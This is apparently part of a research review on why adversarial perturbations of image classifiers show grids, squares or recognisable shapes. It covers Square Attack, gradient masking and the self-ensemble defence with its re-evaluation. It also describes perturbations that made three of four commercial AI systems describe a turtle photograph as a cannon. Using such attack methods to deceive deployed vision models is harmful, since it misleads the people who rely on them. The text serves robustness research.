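A vision transformer first multiplies the values in each square patch of the image by the same matrix W to get a list of numbers called a token. This is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width, so the 2 by 2 example applies with larger cells. With 4 by 4 patches, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 64 tokens, each computed from 48 values (16 pixels in three colours).

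If g(p) is the gradient that reaches the token for patch p, the gradient for the pixels in that patch is Wᵀg(p). Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border therefore depend on different token gradients. W doesn't guarantee that their pixel gradients match, so the gradient can jump at every border. Since every patch uses the same W, a small motif can also repeat across patches that receive similar gradients.

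An unstrided 3 by 3 convolution has no such borders. Nine kernel positions cover each pixel, and six of those also cover the pixel next to it, wherever the pair is in the image.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on two vision transformers and two ResNets, using ImageNet images and a budget of one brightness level. The transformers' perturbations lined up clearly with the patch borders, while the ResNets' had no such spatial order. In all four networks, the perturbation was still strongest around the main object.

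The sign step can't be the cause, because the grid also appears with an L2 budget. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) drew L2 perturbations for several ImageNet networks with standard training and found a grid for the networks that divide the image into tokens. The grid looked stronger for DeiT, a transformer with no convolutions after the patch step, than for XCiT, which mixes convolutions with attention. This is probably because convolutions let information cross the borders between patches. But the two designs differ in other ways, and the comparison is a visual judgement from a few pictures.

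### Average pooling

Average pooling replaces each block of pixels with its mean. If a network first pools a 32 by 32 image down to 8 by 8, each pixel has a weight of one sixteenth in the mean of its 4 by 4 block. All 16 pixels in the block then have the same gradient, g/16, where g is the gradient with respect to the mean. An image of this gradient consists of 64 flat squares, and after a sign step each square has one of the eight colours described earlier.

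Flat squares are also the most efficient way to attack such a network. Changing all 16 pixels in a block by 8 levels in the same direction moves the block's mean by 8. If each pixel moves up or down by 8 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the mean typically moves by only 2.

Networks that take in the same image at several resolutions can contain such a step. An ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet averages its features over all positions just before the final layer instead of pooling its input, so the gradient for each feature starts out the same everywhere. The gradient then passes back through every convolution before reaching the pixels, which removes any flat squares. However, its uniform start resembles the condition that produced such a regular grid in the 2 by 2 example.

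Other ways of shrinking an image leave different marks:

- Keeping one pixel from each block gives isolated dots.
- Bilinear interpolation by a factor of four, in its common form without extra smoothing, reads only the four central pixels of each 4 by 4 block. This gives small squares with gaps between them.
- Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block and sends the gradient only to that pixel. Its position depends on the image, so there is no fixed grid.

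### Squares and stripes from the attack

With Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, the blocks come from the attack itself. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for an attacker who can see a network's scores but not its weights. With an L-infinity budget it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by the full budget, at random.
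2. Choose a square at a random position and a random direction for each colour channel. Push the whole square to the limit of the budget in those directions.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next best class. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with progressively smaller squares until the network's answer changes or the attempts run out.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the first squares covered 30% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 attempts, the published schedule starts with squares 18 pixels wide and shrinks them to 9 pixels after 50 attempts, 4 after 1,000 and 1 after 8,000.

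Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because a convolution kernel reacts most strongly when the attack has changed every pixel under it. A square has more positions where the kernel fits entirely inside than any other shape of the same area. With 36 pixels to change, a 6 by 6 square has 16 such positions for a 3 by 3 kernel. A 4 by 9 rectangle has 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle has 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually have none.

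They also tested other shapes and starting patterns on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to fool it.

| Shape of each change | Colour within the change | Starting pattern | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for each pixel | Random noise | 393 |
| Scattered pixels | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 339 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Vertical stripes | 153 |
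| Rectangle | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 93 |
| Square | Uniform | Random noise | 91 |
| Square | Uniform | Horizontal stripes | 83 |
| Square | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 73 |

Every version fooled the network on all the test images it had originally classified correctly. The first would produce speckle and the last produces stripes and squares, so the visible shapes make the attack faster but aren't necessary for it to succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks in general are especially sensitive to stripes. The shapes' efficiency reflects that general sensitivity, and we can infer very little from it about what a particular network has learned about dogs or trucks.

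Training still affects the perturbation's appearance indirectly, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. On a standard VGG-16 for ImageNet, the median successful attack took one attempt, so in at least half of the successful attacks the opening stripes were enough and the perturbation contains no squares. A more robust network would take more attempts to fool, so the perturbation would contain more and smaller squares. The L2 version looks different because it starts from a 5 by 5 grid of tiles, each with two strong spots of opposite sign that fade outwards.

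AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, so stripes and squares are usually rare in its results. When Croce and Hein added the last two attacks to their evaluation of seven adversarially trained ImageNet networks, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. These patterns can be much more common for networks with gradient masking. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the scores small, accuracy at 16/255 was 27.0% after one run of PGD and 7.2% after Square Attack. Running PGD and then Square Attack would leave at least 19.8% of the test images with a perturbation from Square Attack. A viewer might easily mistake the resulting blocks for an effect of the defence.

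### Grids that appear with training

Adversarial training can introduce grids into a network's weights. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared the first-layer kernels of ImageNet networks trained with standard and adversarial methods. The kernels were broadly similar, but the adversarially trained networks also had kernels with grid-like or checkerboard-like patterns. These patterns were similar in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 but different in AlexNet, an older design, so Itazuri and colleagues suggest that they depend partly on the architecture.

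They drew kernels rather than perturbations, but the two are closely related. The gradient at the pixels is a weighted sum of first-layer kernels, so a grid in the kernels can pass straight into the perturbation. Strides may also contribute to the patterns. The first layers of these networks are strided, so the perturbations used in training may have contained a grid that the kernels adapted to. This is speculation, and it may not apply to CIFAR-10 ResNets, whose first layers have 3 by 3 kernels and no stride. Kernels that small also have little room for a visible grid.

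Menn and colleagues came closer to a direct observation when they found faint checkerboards for a single network by averaging the perturbations from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the pattern was barely visible. With 0.6 it was much clearer, and its period had changed.

Menn and colleagues suggest only that the cause may be related to known checkerboard artefacts in neural networks. Strides would explain the first observation well. Noise of 0.6 almost hides the photograph, so the parts of the gradient that depend on the photograph mostly average out. The parts that depend on a pixel's position in the frame remain, including any grid from the strides. The change of period is harder to explain. Strided layers at different depths produce grids with different periods, and heavy noise might change which grid dominates,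 but the experiment doesn't test this.

Some defences deliberately build blocks into training. AprilPyone and Kiya proposed scrambling images in small blocks with a secret key, using the same rearrangement in every block, and training the network only on scrambled images. An attacker who knows the key can compute the gradient for the scrambled image and then put each value back in its original place. This should turn smooth patches in the gradient into speckle within each block, and any regularity tied to a position in the block should repeat from block to block. Rearranging a block doesn't change its average brightness, so the network can still use brightness as a cue. An attack on that cue would lighten or darken whole blocks, which would look much like the squares from average pooling.

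These predictions concern only the scrambling step. Testing an untrained network with the same scrambling step would show how much of the pattern comes from the scrambling and how much from training.

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test is to shift the photograph sideways by one pixel and run the attack again. A grid caused by strides, patches or pooling should stay in place, while the outline of an object should move with it. The squares from Square Attack should move whenever the random choices change, even if the photograph doesn't.

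The table extends this reasoning to two more tests. Its entries are predictions for CIFAR-10, not results.

| Source of the pattern | Photograph moves by one pixel | Untrained network of the same design | PGD replaces Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strides, patches or pooling | Stays in place | Usually remains | Appears or remains |
| Square Attack | No fixed place | Remains | Disappears |
| Weights learned in training | Stays in place if tied to a stride | Disappears | Appears or remains |
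| Something in the photograph | Moves with it | May remain | May remain |

An untrained network can produce recognisable shapes as well as grids. Itazuri and colleagues drew gradient maps for ResNets with random weights and found that nearly all their methods gave pictures a person could interpret. They attribute this to the way convolutions connect neighbouring pixels. An outline in a perturbation therefore does not prove that the network has learned the object's shape.

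Another form of the shift test keeps the photograph still and moves the finished perturbation. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, ran a version of this test on ImageNet. Their attack replaced a 16 by 16 pixel square that exactly covered one of the transformer's patches, instead of adding a faint change to the whole image. They then moved the square and measured how often it still fooled the network.

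| Network | Moved by 1 pixel | Moved by 16 pixels | Moved by 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small (transformer) | 0.27% | 8.43% | 4.26% |
| DeiT-tiny (transformer) | 2.54% | 29.15% | 18.19% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.56% |

On the transformers, moving the square 16 pixels weakened the attack far less than moving it one pixel, because after 16 pixels the square again covered exactly one patch. Gu and colleagues call the attack "highly effective" after such a move, which is generous for DeiT-small, where the attack succeeded 61.5% of the time with the square in its original position. But the difference between the 1-pixel and 16-pixel results is clear evidence that the attack depended on the patch grid.

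This dependence can change with training. On a standard DeiT, Croce and Hein found that squares covering one patch raised the loss much more than squares straddling four patches. An adversarially trained DeiT did not show the same difference.

To test whether a perturbation depends on the downsampling grid of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one could shift it by 7, 8 and 9 pixels. All three shifts move it about equally far from the object it was made for, but only a shift of 8 lines it up again with all three strided stages. If it works better after a shift of 8 than after 7 or 9, it depends on the grid. For a transformer with 4 by 4 patches, the same test would use shifts of 3, 4 and 5 pixels.

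A faint grid is easier to measure than to see. To check for a period of 2, one can sort the pixels into four groups by whether their row and column are even or odd, then average the gradient's size in each group over many images. Without a grid, the four averages should be nearly equal. For 4 by 4 patches, one can compare the differences between neighbouring pixels across patch borders with those inside patches. In each row of a CIFAR-10 image, 7 of the 31 pairs of neighbours straddle a border. Both measurements should use the stored numbers rather than a saved picture, because JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can add a grid with the same period as the last strided stage of a ResNet-18.

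## Interpretable perturbations without adversarial training

The way a network takes in an image can leave a grid in its perturbations, and may also make them easier to recognise. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a classifier that had no adversarial training but whose perturbations resembled the target class. It also seemed about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Other researchers then designed attacks against this defence that removed most of its apparent robustness, so its recognisable perturbations were a poor guide to its robustness.

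### Four copies of each image

The classifier sees every photograph at four resolutions at once:

1. Shrink the 32-pixel image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarge each version to the original size.
2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the four copies, so that the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the eye, which makes small involuntary movements and never works from a single still image. They started with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it on ordinary CIFAR photographs. They had to use a low learning rate because at higher rates the network could reach the same accuracy on unaltered images without becoming robust.

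If shrinking takes a plain average of the pixels, it affects a perturbation much as average pooling does. Random speckle of 8 levels fades to a typical change of 4 levels in the 16-pixel copy, 2 in the 8-pixel copy and 1 in the 4-pixel copy, while an evenly brightened 8 by 8 block keeps its full strength in all of them. An attack that must affect all four copies will therefore tend to produce broad patches rather than speckle.

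### Predictions from inside the network

The second part of the defence uses the network's internal layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output, so every layer makes its own prediction. When they attacked the final prediction on CIFAR-10 images, most of the earlier layers still gave the original class. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on late ones. An attack on the combined prediction of many layers has to fool many of them with the same perturbation.

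Averaging the layers' scores would leave a weakness, because one layer with an extreme score could decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined them with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From the results for each class, subtract the highest result that any predictor gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. The class with the highest median wins.

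In this invented example, an attack makes predictor C give "truck" a huge score. Each cell lists the values for dog, cat and truck.

| Predictor | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −1, −5 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| C | 2, 1, 20 | −18, −19, 0 | −18, −18, 0 |
| Combined | Average: 3.7, 2.3, 7 | | Median: 0, −1, −3 |

The average gives "truck" and CrossMax gives "dog". A plain median of the original scores would also have given "dog", but in tests with ten separately trained ResNet-18s and an attack of 4/255, the two subtractions raised accuracy from 4% to 22%. Accuracy was 0% with the second subtraction alone, or with the two in reverse order.

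For the layers of a single network, which differ in quality, the rule takes a value near the top, such as the third highest, instead of the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the result a self-ensemble. Their strongest classifier combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs.

### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

Fort and Lakshminarayanan aim to support what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. This is the converse of the more familiar observation that robust networks tend to have recognisable perturbations.

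Most of their pictures come from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In one set, they changed test photographs over 400 steps, with a budget of up to 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack drew an edge down the middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. An elephant turned green and spiky as the attack moved it toward the class "dinosaur". At 64/255, AutoAttack turned parts of a bicycle frame into the body of a snake.

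In another set of images, they started from plain grey and raised the score of a chosen class. They printed four results for each of the 100 classes, so they did not show only the classes that worked best. The same procedure produced noise on a standard ResNet-152 and, in their words, "suggestive patterns, but not real images" on a leading adversarially trained network. They also tested two of the pictures on the other networks. Both other networks recognised the apple made with the multi-resolution classifier, but each of their own apples was recognised only by the network used to make it.

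These pictures show large perturbations, made with 8 to 16 times the standard budget or without a small limit. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also printed six attacked images that fooled their most robust classifier. In one, a crab gained a mushroom's stalk. They give an understandable explanation for each mistake, but they already knew the true label and the classifier's wrong one.

The robust accuracies looked just as good. The table gives the reported results for the three combined self-ensembles at 8/255, measured with the version of AutoAttack meant for classifiers with random components.

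| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 128 | 512 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.20% | 67.71% |
| Robust accuracy they reported | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Accuracy listed for the first attack | 68.75% | 40.63% |
| Accuracy listed for the second attack | 68.75% | 37.32% |
| Best adversarially trained network at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

With only 128 images, the CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so its apparent place near the top of the leaderboard was uncertain even if the attack was adequate. (RobustBench would not have accepted the classifier anyway, because of its random components.)

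The reported figures are also higher than those for the individual attacks, which is odd. This is probably because they come from feeding the attacked images back into the classifier, where new noise and shifts can lead it to correctly classify an image that had just fooled it. On CIFAR-100, 48.16% would be a record but 37.32% would not, so the choice of figure matters a great deal.

### The re-evaluation

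In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported that the defence was not robust. They acknowledged that the recognisable perturbations were perhaps even more convincing than its resistance to strong attacks. But they found severe gradient masking, which they traced to the randomness and to the way the defence combines its predictions. An attack adapted to those two features did far better than AutoAttack. Their corrected results, from February 2025, are for the standard budget of 8/255:

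| Dataset | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The definition of CrossMax shows one way in which masking can arise. Write a(i, c) for predictor i's score for class c minus its highest score for any class. The second step subtracts the same number from every predictor's value for a class, so the rule reduces to

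combined score of c = median of a(i, c) − maximum of a(i, c), both taken over the predictors i.

On an ordinary photograph of a dog, most predictors rank "dog" first, so the median and the maximum for "dog" are both exactly zero, and they stay at zero when the image changes slightly. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that should lower the correct class's score is therefore zero.

The part of the gradient that raises the score of a wrong class is misleading too. It depends on only two predictors, the median one and the one that rates the wrong class highest, and the score rises when the second predictor's value falls. An attack that follows this gradient towards "truck" is therefore pushed to lower the "truck" value in the predictor it is closest to fooling. The same happens when the third-highest value replaces the median.

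Randomness adds to the problem, because the gradient for one draw of noise and shifts may not be useful for the next. Attackers usually average gradients over many draws to address this.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented part of this as a strength. The predictor that matters for a class changes as the attack proceeds, which they describe as a game of cat and mouse. This makes it harder to find perturbations that fool the classifier, but it doesn't eliminate them.

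They had also tested for masking. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with a little adversarial training, replacing the ranked value with a plain average reduced robust accuracy from 57.81% to about 40%. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But every version they compared kept the random noise and shifts, so the test couldn't rule out masking caused by those. The adversarial training could also account for some of the remaining robust accuracy.

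### An error in the attack, and a reply

The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this figure depended on a programming error. The attack ran up to 20 successive rounds of PGD. Each round kept its changes within 8 levels, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after the first round, 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160.

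Two members of the other group acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. One of Fort's examples has a change of 83 levels and obvious noise, so looking at the attacked images might have exposed the error early.

Fort also objected that the other group had attacked a quick public demonstration of the defence. He built a stronger version from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and attacked it within the proper budget. In preliminary results, it had a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which he considers non-trivial.

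The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Both found that an adapted attack lowers accuracy much more than AutoAttack did, and both found some robustness left, whereas a standard network typically has none at this budget. If Fort's figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of both the original 48% and the 42.67% that adversarial training had already achieved.

Fort also argues that a benchmark shouldn't count a successful attack as a failure when people agree with the classifier's label. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images and a short list of classes. The classifier had labeled a picture of a house as a road and a picture of the sea as a mountain, and by his account the audience overwhelmingly agreed with it. The same concern applies to the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues.

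But Fort says only that such cases are not infrequent, and gives no counts. If robust accuracy is a little over 20%, well over half of the images that the classifier normally gets right must have a successful perturbation. We can't tell from two examples how many of those perturbations would also change a person's answer. In the more systematic CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, only 11% of the attacked images that the network got wrong misled most viewers in the same way.

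### Recognisable pictures from ordinary networks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained recognisable images from ordinary pretrained networks by changing only the attack. Instead of searching for one perturbation P at full resolution, they wrote it as a sum,

P = Σ enlarge(Pᵣ), summed over the resolutions r,

and adjusted all the layers Pᵣ at once. For ImageNet-sized pictures, r ran from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224.

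Summing the layers makes broad shapes appear long before fine speckle, although the full-resolution layer alone could still produce any pattern. Take a 32-pixel image with layers at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and suppose that enlarging copies each coarse value into a block. A gradient step then changes each coarse value in proportion to the sum of the gradients in its block. If the gradient is 1 at all 64 pixels of an 8 by 8 block, each of those pixels changes by 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, the block sums are zero and each pixel changes by only 1 unit.

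A series of pictures made with CLIP, the image-and-caption network, separates the ingredients. The target was a photograph of the University of Cambridge:

- A plain full-resolution attack gave noise.
- With random noise added during the search, there was a hint of structure.
- With random shifts as well, the shapes of buildings appeared.
- With all the resolutions, the picture was fully recognisable.

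So the sum over resolutions accounts for only part of the effect, since the shifts had already produced buildings.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied the same method to seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers at once. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced identified what all eight resulting pictures were meant to show. Using seven networks probably helped too, as averaging over networks did for Menn and colleagues.

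These results separate two causes of a recognisable perturbation.

| Network | How the attack writes the perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 | Single full-resolution layer | Noise-like |
| Multi-resolution ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 | Single full-resolution layer | Recognisable |
| Standard CLIP | Single full-resolution layer | Noise-like |
| Standard CLIP | All resolutions, with noise and shifts | Recognisable |
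| Seven standard ImageNet classifiers | All resolutions, with noise and shifts | Recognisable |

The model causes the change in the second row, and the attack causes it in the last two. The two causes may work in much the same way. In the multi-resolution classifier, the gradient passes back through the shrunken and shifted copies before it reaches the pixels, which favours broad patterns. The other method builds this preference into the attack instead of the network. Running the same attack on a network with random weights placed behind the copies could show how much of the perturbations' appearance comes from the copies alone.

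This complicates the hypothesis, because ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP networks are easy to fool with faint noise, yet a suitable search also finds recognisable images for them. Whether attacks on a model look interpretable therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. One could repair the hypothesis by requiring that *every* perturbation within the budget that changes the model's prediction also changes what people see. A model that met this requirement would be robust to unnoticeable changes, almost by definition. But a gallery can't show that a model meets this requirement, because it contains only the perturbations that one search found. Gradient masking makes the gallery even less representative by hiding some of the faint perturbations that fool the model.

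Recognisable perturbations can also change the output of other models, so their appearance is not just an artefact of the display. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used open CLIP-type networks to alter a photograph of a sea turtle so that it matched "a cannon" more closely. Four commercial AI systems still described a turtle when the perturbation size was 20/255, but three of them described a cannon at 30/255. The pattern evidently contained features that networks with different training also use, even though the networks that generated it were not robust.

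### Random Mask and Defective Convolutional Networks

A similar claim had already appeared for CIFAR-10. Luo, Cai and colleagues described the same basic design in two papers, *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) and *RANDOM MASK* (2020). Before training, they chose random neurons in the early layers of a convolutional network and permanently set their output to zero. Each channel had its own pattern of zeroed neurons, and in some networks they zeroed 90% of the neurons in those layers. Dropout, a common training method, also zeroes random neurons, but it picks new ones at each training step and uses all of them at test time.

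They expected the gaps to disrupt fine texture and make the network rely more on shape. To check this, they cut ImageNet photographs into a grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles, which preserves texture but destroys overall shape. With a 4 by 4 grid, a standard ResNet-18 classified 82.66% of the shuffled photographs correctly, while a network with 70% of its early neurons silenced classified 64.00% correctly.

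The CIFAR-10 pictures show attacks with budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, two and four times the standard one. In one comparison, a standard network and a masked one each classified an attacked version of the same photograph as "frog". The standard network's version looked like the original with added noise, while the masked network's version could pass for a frog. Luo and colleagues write that such images often fool people, and that people can hardly recognise most of the others. They support this with selected examples and don't describe a test with viewers.

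Their main evidence of robustness comes from transferred attacks. These are the results for Random Mask:

| Network | Unaltered images | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 95.33% | 7.56% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 86.00% |
| Random Mask | 90.08% | 90.30% |

The middle row shows that such a test proves little, since direct PGD had reduced the same network's accuracy to 45.8%. Transfer also fails when two networks process the image differently, and a network with most of its early neurons missing probably does. When Luo and colleagues silenced 90% of the early neurons, accuracy under a transferred one-step attack at 16/255 was 79.93%. When they silenced the same share as whole channels, which leaves no gaps in the remaining channels, accuracy was 19.00%. The irregular gaps clearly matter, but this result doesn't establish whether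 they make the network robust or just different from the network used to generate the attack.

Luo and colleagues also report that Random Mask improves accuracy under direct attacks, and they deny that it masks gradients. A more informative figure comes from the defective networks, which they tested with the boundary attack. This attack uses only the network's answers, so misleading gradients can't stop it. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network gets wrong, then moves back towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. For each network, Luo and colleagues give the median squared change per value over 500 CIFAR-10 images. Converted to the usual L2 measure, the results are:

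| Network | Median squared change per value | Equivalent L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0.0000073 | 0.15 |
| Defective ResNet-18 | 0.000035 | 0.33 |

The gaps made the network a little over twice as hard to fool. But the attack still fooled it on half of the images with L2 changes of at most 0.33, below the standard budget of 0.5. Its robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most about 50%, and a stronger attack could show that it is much lower. Boychev's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 64.6% accuracy under PGD at the same budget.

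The printed perturbations are also much larger than the ones that were enough to fool the network. Changing every value by 16 levels gives an L2 size of about 3.5, more than ten times the median for the defective ResNet-18.

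## Tests of whether visible structure shows what a model uses

The multi-resolution classifier had recognisable perturbations but little robustness. This is only one exception, so it doesn't show how appearance and robustness are connected in general. Other researchers have tested the connection by changing how a network is trained, or what its input contains, and measuring the effect.

Much of this work concerns perceptually aligned gradients. When an attack follows these gradients far enough, recognisable features of the target class appear in the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers also use the term for a single gradient that highlights the relevant parts of a photograph when displayed as an image. A network's gradients could fit one of these definitions without fitting the other.

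### Networks smoothed with random noise

The early examples of aligned gradients all came from adversarial training, so the pictures might have been a side effect of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing. This method replaces a network's output f(x) with its average output over noisy copies of the image:

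F(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ], where the noise in each value has standard deviation σ.

The underlying network trains on photographs with the same kind of noise added, and no attack takes place during training. If the two most probable classes have average probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 80% and 20%, the limit is 0.42. This is a proof about every possible perturbation, so gradient masking can't explain the robustness, although in practice the averages are estimates from random samples.

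Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and ran targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 40, which allows a typical change of about 26 brightness levels per value. The images took on features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, while those from a standard network only became noisier. With more smoothing, the attack tended to produce a single object rather than parts of it scattered across the image.

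The researchers judged these pictures by eye, and the budget was nearly a hundred times the guaranteed radius in the example above. The attack may also have contributed to the pictures' appearance, because each step averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies, which reduces speckle. With one copy per step, the pictures were only slightly less developed, but using fresh noise at each of the 300 steps still averages out some of it. Running the same attack on a network trained without noise would show how much the averaging contributes.

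*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for that finding. It derives how the cross-entropy loss on noisy images changes as the noise grows, and interprets the result as an objective that aligns gradients.

### What a single class score can hide

Kaur and colleagues raised the target class's score instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss, because this made the pictures look better. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give a reason why that choice matters.

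Take any function g of the image and add it to all the class scores, so that z(i) becomes z(i) + g(x). The probability of class i is then

e^(z(i) + g) / Σ e^(z(j) + g) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j),

because the factor e^g cancels. The altered network gives every image the same probabilities as before, so it has the same accuracy and makes the same mistakes. But the gradient of each score is now ∇z(i) + ∇g, and g can be anything. If g measures how closely an image matches a fixed drawing of a horse, multiplied by a large number, the gradient of the "truck" score will look like a horse.

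*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an ImageNet VGG19. After a change of this kind, heatmaps computed from the scores were badly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The problem can also occur without deliberate tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes an input value that raises all the scores equally. This value has a large gradient for each score but doesn't affect the answer.

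The cross-entropy loss doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is an average of the differences ∇z(i) − ∇z(y), weighted by the class probabilities, and adding ∇g to both terms leaves each difference unchanged. Suppose that at one pixel the scores for dog, cat and truck have slopes of 2, 1 and −1, and that the classes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. For a dog photograph, the slope of the loss is 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1. If g adds 50 to each score's slope, the slope of the loss is still 0.1 × (51 − 52) = −0.1.

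The argument therefore applies to saliency maps and attacks based on a single class score, but not to ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss or to attacks that use differences between scores. It applies to Kaur and colleagues' main pictures. The pictures they made from the smoothed network with cross-entropy resembled the target less.

Loss gradients can also mislead when the loss contains a very fine ripple, such as the ε·sin(mx) that Srinivas and Fleuret add. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10, so a drawing of the gradient at one photograph could show almost anything. This is similar to gradient masking, and an attacker could get around it by comparing losses at points further apart. The cancellation therefore protects loss-based perturbations from a shift in the scores, but it doesn't ensure that every loss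 gradient describes the model reliably.

### Scores as a model of photographs

If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that those of ordinary networks have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier's scores also act as a rough model of what photographs look like. In this reading, z(i) is the logarithm of how probable an image of class i is, up to a constant, and its gradient points towards more typical images of that class. With equally common classes, Bayes' rule splits this density gradient into two parts:

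∇log p(x | i) = ∇log p(i | x) + ∇log p(x).

The first part separates class i from the others. The second makes the image more like a photograph of any kind and is the same for every class, so it cancels in the loss just as g does. A picture made by raising one score may therefore look realistic partly because of something the network doesn't use to choose between classes.

To test their explanation, Srinivas and Fleuret trained CIFAR-100 ResNet-18s with extra terms in the loss. One term, score matching, pulls the network's density gradients towards those of real photographs, another pushes them away, and a third penalises large gradients. The researchers then generated images from random starting points by raising one class score, and had a separately trained network classify them.

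| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density gradients pushed away from real ones | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Density gradients pulled towards real ones | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Large gradients penalised | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The last column ranges from 16% to 80%, while accuracy on photographs varies by less than six points. We therefore can't tell much about how well a network classifies from how recognisable its pictures are. The researchers don't explain why the gradient penalty worked better than score matching. None of the images looked realistic, though those in the last two rows were smoother.

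Another test measured the standard network's accuracy after replacing the pixels that a gradient map ranked as least important with the image's average value. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own maps did. A map computed on one network can predict another network's behaviour well because it describes the photographs well.

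### Training a network to have aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. Instead of making a network robust and looking at its gradients, they trained it to have aligned gradients and then measured its robustness. Their loss is

L(x, y) + λ · Σ [ 1 − cos(∇z(t), d(x, t)) ], summed over every class t,

where d(x, t) is the direction in which the gradient of class t's score should point. The cosine compares only directions, so each added term is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The network never trains on a perturbed image.

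No dataset comes with the "correct" directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes:

- *One image:* from the photograph x towards one arbitrary training photograph of class t.
- *Class mean:* towards the average of all training photographs of class t.
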